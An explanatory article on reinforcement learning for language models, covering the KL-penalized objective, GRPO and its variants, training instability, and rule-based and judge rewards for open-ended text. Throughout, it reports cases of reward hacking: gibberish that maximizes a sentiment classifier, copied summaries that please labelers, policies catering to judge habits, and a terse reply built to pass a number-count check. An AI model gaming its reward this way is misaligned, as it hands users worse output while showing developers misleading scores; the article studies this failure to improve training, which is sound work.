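# Reinforcement learning on open-ended text: why it becomes unstable, and why good rewards are hard to build

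## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually apply it late in building a language model. They first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions well, so they fine-tune it, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. It requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, but not an example of the ideal answer. In mathematics and programming, answers are often easy to score reliably, because a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run the code. Advice, essays, stories and reports have no comparable check, and many of the problems with this kind of training arise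 because their scores are only estimates of quality.

### The loop

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the *policy*. The *starting model* is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

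Every round of training has the same steps. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples several answers to each, which differ because sampling involves chance. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number. An update changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round uses new answers sampled from the updated policy.

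Two papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek show the scale of this training. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 sampled answers per question and a single update after each round of sampling. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, or more than five million answers in total. The policy itself generated all of these answers, so an answer it never samples receives no score, and no update can directly make that answer more likely.

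Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token, without a reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers by hired labelers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no written answers.

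Reward training commonly starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Papers often call this starting model the "base model", a term that elsewhere means a network trained only to predict the next token. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the term for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its 3B version, both of which could already follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception, because Guo and colleagues deliberately skipped SFT and started from the raw DeepSeek-V3-Base. When a paper reports a gain "over the base model" and that model was a raw predictor, part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form at all, which an instruction-tuned model has mostly learned already.

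### The objective

Most versions of the loop aim at the same quantity. In the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give as standard, with a slight change of notation, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

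Here *x* is a prompt from the training set 𝒟, and *y* is an answer that the policy samples for it. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over sampled answers. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's score. The reference policy π_ref is normally the starting model, and β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the second term.

That second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

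$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the starting model have the same distribution over answers, and it grows as the policy favours answers the starting model would rarely give. If the policy produces an answer a hundred times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6. With the penalty coefficient β set to 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.46, so the answer needs at least that much extra reward to offset it.

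The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used to check how close their training came to the optimum:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its score. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when the coefficient β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. With a small β, a modestly higher score therefore makes an answer much more likely, even when the difference in score is an error.

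The main reason for the penalty is that a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which their reward was valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because they had asked their labelers to judge only style. The penalty does not guarantee good content. In one of their runs, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. The policy soon produced fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

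The penalty weight β varies widely between papers. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 on two summarization tasks, Shao and colleagues used 0.04, and Guo and colleagues used 0.001. These values are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run also replaced its reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from the starting model.

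### Where the score comes from

The objective does not specify *r*. A *rule-based reward* is a score computed by fixed code. For mathematics, Guo and colleagues required the final answer in a set format and compared it with the known solution; for programs, they ran test cases. They also checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Rules for prose are cruder, such as counting words or measuring word overlap with a reference text.

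A *reward model* is a second model that researchers train on preference data to score any answer. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, then trained a network to predict the rankings. Such a model can score a poem as readily as a summary, but its score is a prediction of what the labelers would have preferred. The preferences can also come from another language model. To train their helpfulness reward model, Guo and colleagues had a language model choose between the answers in each of 66,000 pairs.

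A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade answers, with no special training in grading. It can use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weights of the met criteria add up to the score. This fits the scoring more closely to the particular task, but the judge's own habits also affect the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit their rewards, that a policy trained on AI feedback can learn to cater to these habits.

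### What makes a task open-ended

If a prompt asks for 17 times 24, a line of code can confirm that the answer is 408, and no taste or judgement is needed. But the code checks only the result. Wang and colleagues note that a reward for the final answer gives full marks to a correct guess with fabricated working.

Suppose someone writes late at night to say her chest has felt tight since a stressful meeting, and asks whether she should worry. Code can count the words in a reply and look for a mention of emergency care, and a doctor could rule out some replies as dangerous. Many good replies would remain. They might differ in their follow-up questions, how much they explain and the order of their points, and no check can determine whether a reply calms her without falsely reassuring her.

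Ouyang and colleagues give an example of what users request, a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program can check that the story mentions a bear, a seal and the beach, and a judge can confirm that the bear gets home. Three dull sentences would pass, because these checks don't measure whether the story is worth reading, which is the point of the request.

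An *open-ended task* is one with many acceptable answers and no procedure for determining whether a given answer is right. A checker can still verify parts of an answer, as the patient's question shows, but treating the result as a measure of the whole answer is risky.

The difficulty remains when people do the judging. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four short texts. Two hired labelers made the same choice 38 per cent of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46 per cent when judging summaries, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The researchers, who knew exactly what they were looking for, agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time. All four texts came from one model and were often close in quality, so these rates probably understate how well people agree on larger differences. But the training loop repeatedly produces such close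 comparisons between answers from one model.

These tasks are also common. Of the prompts to OpenAI's models that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, 45.6 per cent were requests to generate text, 11.2 per cent were requests to brainstorm, and 2.6 per cent were questions to be answered from a supplied text. The sample is old and comes from users of a developers' tool, so today's mix will differ.

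### A short history

Researchers first developed training on human preferences for simple simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model in 2019 and found that 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change its writing style. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to general user requests. Labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Their algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), needs an additional network to estimate how well an answer is going. In 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which drops that network and compares several answers to the same question with one another. They used it for mathematics, still with a learned reward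 model. Guo and colleagues then combined GRPO with fixed rules on a large scale and made it widely known. Li and colleagues were among those who applied it to open-ended text in 2025, and they considered the lack of objective criteria the central obstacle. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists rubric grading among the settings in which policies exploit their evaluators.

### What "unstable" can mean

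People who work on this training use the word "instability" for troubles that have different causes and call for different repairs.

Sometimes a training run collapses because updates change the policy too much. The text breaks down and the reward falls, so the problem is visible on the training curve. Guo and colleagues encountered milder forms of this problem. They warn that training may become unstable if the clip ratio, which limits how much each update can change the policy, is too high. In the last stage of training, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

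In other runs the score curve looks excellent while the quality of the text falls. A policy is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while damaging it. Ziegler and colleagues produced a clear case by removing the KL penalty. They trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. The continuations averaged 99.97 per cent positive, but they were gibberish, with runs like "easily easily easily".

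The outputs can also become alike. In the published samples from that same run, a love scene, a quarrel over a dress and a conversation about a plane crash all received the same string of words. The researchers tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out. The wording then varied a little between samples, but it was still gibberish and kept returning to the same phrases. The optimizer had found very high scores and stayed there, so a log of the reward alone would have shown no instability.

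Sameness is harmless in arithmetic, where the right answer should come out every time, but it is undesirable in stories. The reward in the objective above cannot penalize it, because *r*(*x*, *y*) is computed from one answer at a time. A thousand users could receive nearly the same story, and every copy could still get a high reward.

Low-quality text can also be fluent. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of summaries, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. The text was fluent and the choice of sentences varied. Labelers preferred it to the human-written reference summaries in 96 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. The researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and concluded that the quality they had measured did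 not match the quality they had wanted. Yet the copied summaries were more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained with SFT alone. Whether that run failed depends on what one wanted from a summary, and such disputes are hard to avoid on open-ended tasks.

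Unstable training and a bad reward also need different fixes. Smaller updates can keep a run from collapsing, but if the reward favours bad text, they only slow the policy's drift toward it. A better reward won't prevent a collapse caused by an update rule that takes steps that are too large.

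## The GRPO update, step by step, and how it becomes unstable

GRPO uses a handful of scores to update the policy's parameters. Most of its known weaknesses come from particular terms in its formula.

### The algorithm

For each prompt *x*, the training program takes these steps:

1. It keeps a copy of the current policy, π_old, and samples a group of *G* answers from it, *y*₁ to *y*_G.
2. The scoring procedure gives each answer a score, *r*₁ to *r*_G.
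3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage.
5. It changes the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable, within a limit called clipping.

In symbols, the advantage is

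$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline, whereas PPO uses a second network to estimate one. Shao and colleagues objected that this network is usually about as large as the policy and must estimate a value at every token, although the reward is usually given only at the last one. Dropping the network saves memory. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually needs more samples per prompt, because it judges each answer only against the other answers to the same prompt.

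The program then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\,\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\;\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Bigg]$$

where |*y*_i| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Right after sampling, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1. The ratios change only if the program makes several updates from one batch of answers. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping had almost no effect. Clipping matters a great deal in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which used 16 updates per batch.

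If a token starts with probability 0.10 and ε has its common setting of 0.2, a positive advantage stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08. The "min" makes the limit one-sided, so clipping never blocks a push back toward the starting probability. For example, if the token has risen to 0.15 but belongs to a below-average answer, it still gets the full downward push, multiplied by its ratio of 1.5.

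The last term is the KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues estimate token by token as

$$\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

This is about 0.19 when the trained policy gives the token twice the reference probability, and 0.31 when it gives half. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps it out of the reward, so it does not affect the advantages.

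### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores four answers out of ten, for two different prompts.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.1, 7.1, 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | 5.5 | 2.69 | −1.30, −0.56, +0.56, +1.30 |

The answers to the first prompt are practically the same, yet the best and worst of them get advantages slightly larger in magnitude than the best and worst answers to the second prompt, which range from poor to excellent. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 would make the problem worse, because the last answer would get +1.73, the largest advantage possible in a group of four.

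If the judge might easily have given the 7.0 answer a 7.2 on another reading, the direction of the first update is close to random. Such errors make every update noisier but tend to cancel over many prompts, whereas a consistent bias does not. If the judge gives an extra tenth of a point for a bulleted list, that tenth decides the order in every close group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns it into a full-sized update towards bulleted lists.

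The advantages also don't depend on the absolute level of the scores. Four bad answers with scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 get the same advantages as the four good answers in the first row, so the policy learns to repeat the least bad one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

On mathematics problems, this amplification is limited. When eight answers are each scored 0 or 1, a group with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can amplify one such group at most 1.5 times as much as another. The standard deviation of judge scores has no such minimum, and in the two rows above it differs by a factor of 38.

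Researchers objected to dividing by the standard deviation even in the milder case. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Liu and colleagues identified a "difficulty bias" in the division and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which skips it and uses only *r*_i minus the group mean. In the example, the outermost answers then get ±0.1 for the first prompt and ±3.5 for the second.

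*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, illustrates the bias with a group that splits seven to one. According to the guide, the group's small standard deviation inflates the advantages, so nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the odd answer out, whose advantage is 2.65 in magnitude, compared with 1 for each answer in a four–four split. But the other seven answers get only 0.38 each. The absolute advantages add up to 5.3 in the seven–one group and 8 in the even group, so the evenly split prompt still has more weight. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the seven–one group's weight from 44 to 66 per cent of the even group's, which is a real distortion but smaller than the guide's wording suggests.

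The effect is stronger with large groups. When groups are large and scores are 0 or 1, GRPO behaves as if it maximized 2 arcsin √*p* rather than *p*, where *p* is the policy's success rate. The slope of that function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much when the policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time as when it succeeds half the time.

Dr. GRPO has drawbacks. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with one correct answer in a group of eight, not dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantage almost threefold, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which multiplies the loss by roughly 1,000 to 30,000. Settings chosen for one version, such as a cap on gradient size, may therefore not suit the other. When a judge scores the text, using raw score differences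 also gives extra weight to prompts where the judge happens to use the whole scale, even if the answers don't really differ more.

Neither version corrects an error caused by the small size of the group. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and the program samples eight answers. In two groups out of three, every answer is wrong and the policy learns nothing. In the mixed groups, the average success rate is about 15 per cent, three times the true rate, so a correct answer gets less credit than it should. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

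### Groups with identical scores

When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty. If the policy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, all the answers are correct in 43 per cent of groups of eight, and this share grows as the policy improves. DAPO found that the number of useful prompts in each batch kept falling, which makes the updates noisier.

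DAPO's fix, dynamic sampling, adds a condition to the objective that each group must have more than zero and fewer than *G* correct answers. The program discards any group that doesn't meet this condition and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper about writing tasks that no program can verify, calls dynamic sampling DAPO's key improvement.

DAPO's own results agree. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a raw predictor with no instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers to each. It tested the result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Plain GRPO reached 30 per cent. The team then added its changes one after another:

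| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Each gain depends on the changes before it, so the table can't show how much any one change would help on its own. The team averaged 32 attempts at the test, which makes the measurement steadier but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

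Dynamic sampling fits open-ended text less well. Exact ties occur with coarse scores, such as whole marks out of five or a rubric with few criteria, but a reward model that scores to several decimal places will hardly ever produce one. Groups of nearly identical answers therefore pass the filter, and dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates the differences between their scores. A filter for judge scores would need to require a minimum spread larger than the judge's noise.

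### Division by answer length

The factor 1/|*y*_i| divides an answer's advantage equally among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token's share is −0.005 when the answer is 200 tokens long and −0.0005 when it is 2,000 tokens long. The update therefore penalizes each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, and reinforces each token more in short good answers than in long ones.

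DAPO reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, that the update barely discouraged them, and that both length and entropy rose in an unhealthy way. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has equal weight. This added only one point of accuracy, but the team kept it because training became more stable. As a side effect, a 2,000-token answer now has ten times as much influence as a 200-token answer in the same group. Dr. GRPO removes |*y*_i| altogether, and *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep growing while accuracy does not.

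Training programs also cut answers off at a maximum length. DAPO first gave every cut-off answer a bad score, which penalized sound reasoning for being long. It then left those answers out of the loss, and accuracy rose by six points. Later it added a gradual penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This penalty changes the reward *r* but not the update rule.

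For a story or a report, the low score for a cut-off answer is partly deserved, because a story without its ending is worse. Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss would remove some noise, but also the penalty for a real fault.

### One advantage for every token

Suppose a policy writes a 1,500-word report on a company. The report is clear and well organized, but one figure is invented, so the judge scores it below the group's average. GRPO then makes every token in the report less likely, including those in the good paragraphs.

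Averaging over enough samples partly corrects this. When a phrase appears equally often in good and bad reports, the updates that raise its probability roughly cancel the ones that lower it. Invented figures appear mostly in bad reports, so most updates make them less likely. This correction is harder for a long text, which has many more tokens but still gets only one score.

Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of the reasoning on mathematics problems. A reward model scored the steps, the program normalized those scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. In the formula, *A*_i becomes *A*_{i,t}. This method requires a scorer that can judge a single step. That is easier for a proof, where a step is often valid or invalid on its own, than for a story, where the third paragraph may be good only because of what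 happens in the tenth.

### Penalizing acceptable answers, and falling entropy

Unless every answer in a group gets the same score, at least one must score below the mean. Answers below the mean are usually wrong in mathematics, but on an open-ended task they may be good. If the policy writes four sensible replies to the woman with the tight chest and their scores differ, GRPO will still make at least one of them less likely.

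Making an answer less likely also affects answers that nobody scored. Ren (2025) calls one such consequence the "squeezing effect" in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. For example, suppose the next token has three candidates, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the least likely one. One large gradient step changes the probabilities to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle candidate loses about half its probability although nothing penalized it, and the most likely candidate gains probability.

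Ren also describes "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, in which good answers gain little probability, or lose some, because penalized answers share tokens with them. His fix is to identify the tokens in a bad answer that training should not penalize and reduce the penalty on them. This raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. Such tokens are harder to identify when good and bad answers differ in tone rather than in a wrong step.

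In the three-token example, entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.19. Entropy here is −∑ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible next tokens, and it approaches zero as one token takes all the probability. DAPO reports that entropy dropped quickly in early runs, until the answers in some groups were nearly identical. It attributes this to the upper clipping bound, which restricts rare tokens much more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops the update from pushing it higher.

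DAPO's fix, "clip-higher", uses separate lower and upper bounds and raises the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28. The difference compounds over rounds of sampling. A token whose probability rises to the limit in every round needs about 22 rounds to go from 1 to 50 per cent under the old bound and 16 under the new one. DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probability of rare tokens down to zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change.

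Low entropy makes the other weaknesses worse. As the answers in a group become more alike, a checker gives them all the same mark, so the prompt provides no learning signal. A judge gives them scores that differ mainly by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that training slows when a reward barely separates the policy's answers.

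DAPO also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. But DAPO scored final answers with a fixed rule, chosen because policies exploit reward models. A developer who uses a judge lacks that protection and has more reason to keep the penalty.

### Ratios over long answers, and mismatched software

Computing the ratio ρ requires the probability with which each token was sampled. In practice, sampling and training often run on different software. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used four processors to generate answers with vLLM, a program built for fast generation, and four others to train the policy with DeepSpeed. Even with the same parameters, two such programs can round numbers differently and so give the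 same token slightly different probabilities. The answers then come from a policy slightly different from the π_old in the formula.

The differences between the training program's probabilities and the sampling program's are tiny for one token but can compound. If the gap is 0.1 per cent per token, always in the same direction, the two probabilities for a 2,000-token response differ by a factor of more than seven. Random gaps mostly cancel. A common correction multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the training program's probability to the sampling program's, and caps that ratio so that no single token can dominate.

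GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the related problem that token ratios become erratic in long answers. It replaces them with one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The program then clips *s*_i in place of each ρ. The rationale, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, is that the reward applies to the whole answer, so the correction should too. For example, if an above-average answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.67, GRPO would clip the first token and update the model using only the other two. In GSPO, the geometric mean of the ratios is about 1, so nothing is clipped and all three tokens contribute to the update.

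GSPO makes credit even coarser, because all tokens in a response now share one ratio as well as one advantage. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that GSPO often needs conservative clipping bounds, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit, and proposes a level between tokens and whole sequences, made up of segments derived from entropy.

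The new ratio may not be the part of GSPO that helps. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of GSPO on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both versions clip whole answers, but only one weights them by *s*_i. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that GSPO may work mainly by leaving out answers whose probability has already changed too much.

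Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from mathematics, as in DAPO's original tests, the tests of Ren's token-level repair and this comparison of GSPO variants. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested the higher clipping bound on free-text answers in their study of antimicrobial prescribing.

### Three training runs

Li, Qiu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to advise on antimicrobial treatment. After SFT on about 35,000 questions and answers, they ran GRPO on 696 cases built from inpatient records. For each case, the policy wrote eight responses and could look up guidelines up to four times. The reward compared its searches and final advice with a reference that a larger model had written, and included a small penalty for repetition. The researchers set the lower clipping bound to 0.1 and the upper one to 0.4.

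The full recipe stayed stable for all 3,500 steps. The researchers then repeated the run four times, changing one component each time, and all four became unstable.

| Run | Instability began near step | Share of steps with a valid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | none | 100% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 3,300 | 94% |
| With whole-word matching | 2,200 | 66% |
| Without the higher clipping bound | 1,700 | 54% |
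| Without reward smoothing | 600 | 18% |

"Reward smoothing" means scoring advice on a continuous scale by its similarity to the reference, so that a nearly right answer gets partial credit. Removing it did the most damage, plausibly because coarser scores left many groups tied or nearly tied, though the study did not test this. The full recipe scored the policy's searches by comparing characters and parts of words, and another change replaced this with whole-word matching. Two of the four changes that caused a breakdown therefore affected how finely the reward measured similarity, and only one affected the update rule.

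Before it failed, the run without the higher clipping bound had an average reward of about 0.73, close to the full recipe's 0.745, so average reward did not distinguish it from the stable run. The 0.73 is the run's average over the whole budget, 0.392, divided by the 54 per cent of steps before the failure, since later steps were counted as zero.

Each version was run only once, so chance may explain part of the order, particularly between 1,700 and 2,200 steps, but the gap between 600 and 3,500 steps is large. Of the three studies, this is the most relevant to open-ended text, although its reward depended on a reference answer for each case, which a request for a short story doesn't have.

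Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to train models not to change their position when a user claims authority but offers no new evidence. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and some prompts were about political opinions. A small classifier scored the answers by estimating whether one text implied or contradicted another. In an early run, the average answer had shrunk to under 60 tokens by step 400, and the KL divergence from the starting model had jumped to 0.74. In the finished version of one model, answers averaged about 271 tokens and the divergence was 0.004.

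According to the researchers, the policy had settled on very short, hedged answers that all got the same low reward. The standard deviation fell to nearly zero, the advantages vanished and learning stopped. This explains why the policy kept giving such answers but not why it started, since equal rewards don't favor any answer over another. The published reward may have contributed, because one of its terms is highest when an answer does not contradict the one the model gave without any pressure, and a vague answer contradicts nothing. The researchers knew about this loophole and added other terms to close it.

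They credit several changes with preventing the collapse. In the main text, they name SFT before reinforcement learning and a KL weight of 0.2, and say that lower weights caused collapse. In an appendix, they credit a length floor, which gives no reward to answers under 60 words. The final recipe included all of these, so the experiment cannot show which of them was enough. The floor doesn't help when all four answers in a group are too short, because all four get zero and the group is tied again. It works only while the policy still writes some longer answers, which SFT makes more likely.

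*RPO* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only mathematics, with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. With a batch size of 576, plain GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks from 43.4 to 49.1. With a batch size of 18, the length of that model's answers collapsed around step 200. By the end of training at this batch size, its score had fallen from 43.4 to 34.8, and the larger model's from 65.6 to 63.7. The smaller batch size gives 32 times as many updates for the same amount of data, each based on far fewer answers. The formula was the same at both batch sizes, so a recipe that is stable in one laboratory can fail in another that uses smaller batches because it has fewer processors.

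Training with partial reasoning optimization, the method Yi and colleagues propose, did not collapse at the small batch size. The method stores earlier answers, cuts off the ending of one, and has the policy write only a new ending. The smaller model reached 48.8 and the larger one stayed at 65.6, though the researchers ran this comparison only once. They acknowledge a drawback: answers with the same beginning are more alike, so their rewards differ less. Many correct solutions in mathematics can share an opening, but the method looks like a poor fit for fiction, where the opening is much of what should vary.

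### A stable update can follow a wrong reward

Suppose a judge that favors confident reassurance scores a falsely comforting reply to the patient 7 and a careful reply 6. If these are the only two answers in the group, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, while Dr. GRPO gives +0.5 and −0.5. DAPO weights their tokens differently, and GSPO clips whole answers. All four methods make the comforting reply more likely because the scores alone determine which answer is reinforced.

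The repairs can even make matters worse, because a run that would have collapsed at step 600 instead keeps learning the judge's mistakes until the developer stops it.

A stable run doesn't always produce a better model, either. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested their models on 100 published clinical cases, with another language model as the judge. The model trained with the full recipe scored 0.627. The run without the higher clipping bound broke down about halfway through, but the best version saved before the breakdown scored 0.626. On the hospital's own cases, the full recipe scored higher, 0.841 against 0.790. The extra 1,800 stable steps may have helped with the kind of case the model had trained on, but they made no measurable difference on the published cases.

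## Rewards computed by fixed rules

A fixed rule takes little compute and always gives the same text the same score, so it avoids the noise that a judge adds. But a poor text can satisfy the rule, as the three dull sentences about the bear and the seal do.

### What code can check

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 25 types of instruction that short Python functions can verify, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 58 harder types in a second benchmark, IFBench. One of them requires two statements for every question in the response.

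Each kind of check has a cheap solution.

| Rule | What the code computes | A cheap way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters, words or tokens | Filler of the right length |
| Format | Presence of headings, bullets or tags | Headings over empty sentences |
| Required words | How often each word occurs | A bare list of the words |
| "Include exactly five numbers" | How many numbers the text contains | Five numbers and nothing else |

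The last of these happened when Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with that constraint. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply passed the check, but three language-model judges gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the request without the constraint.

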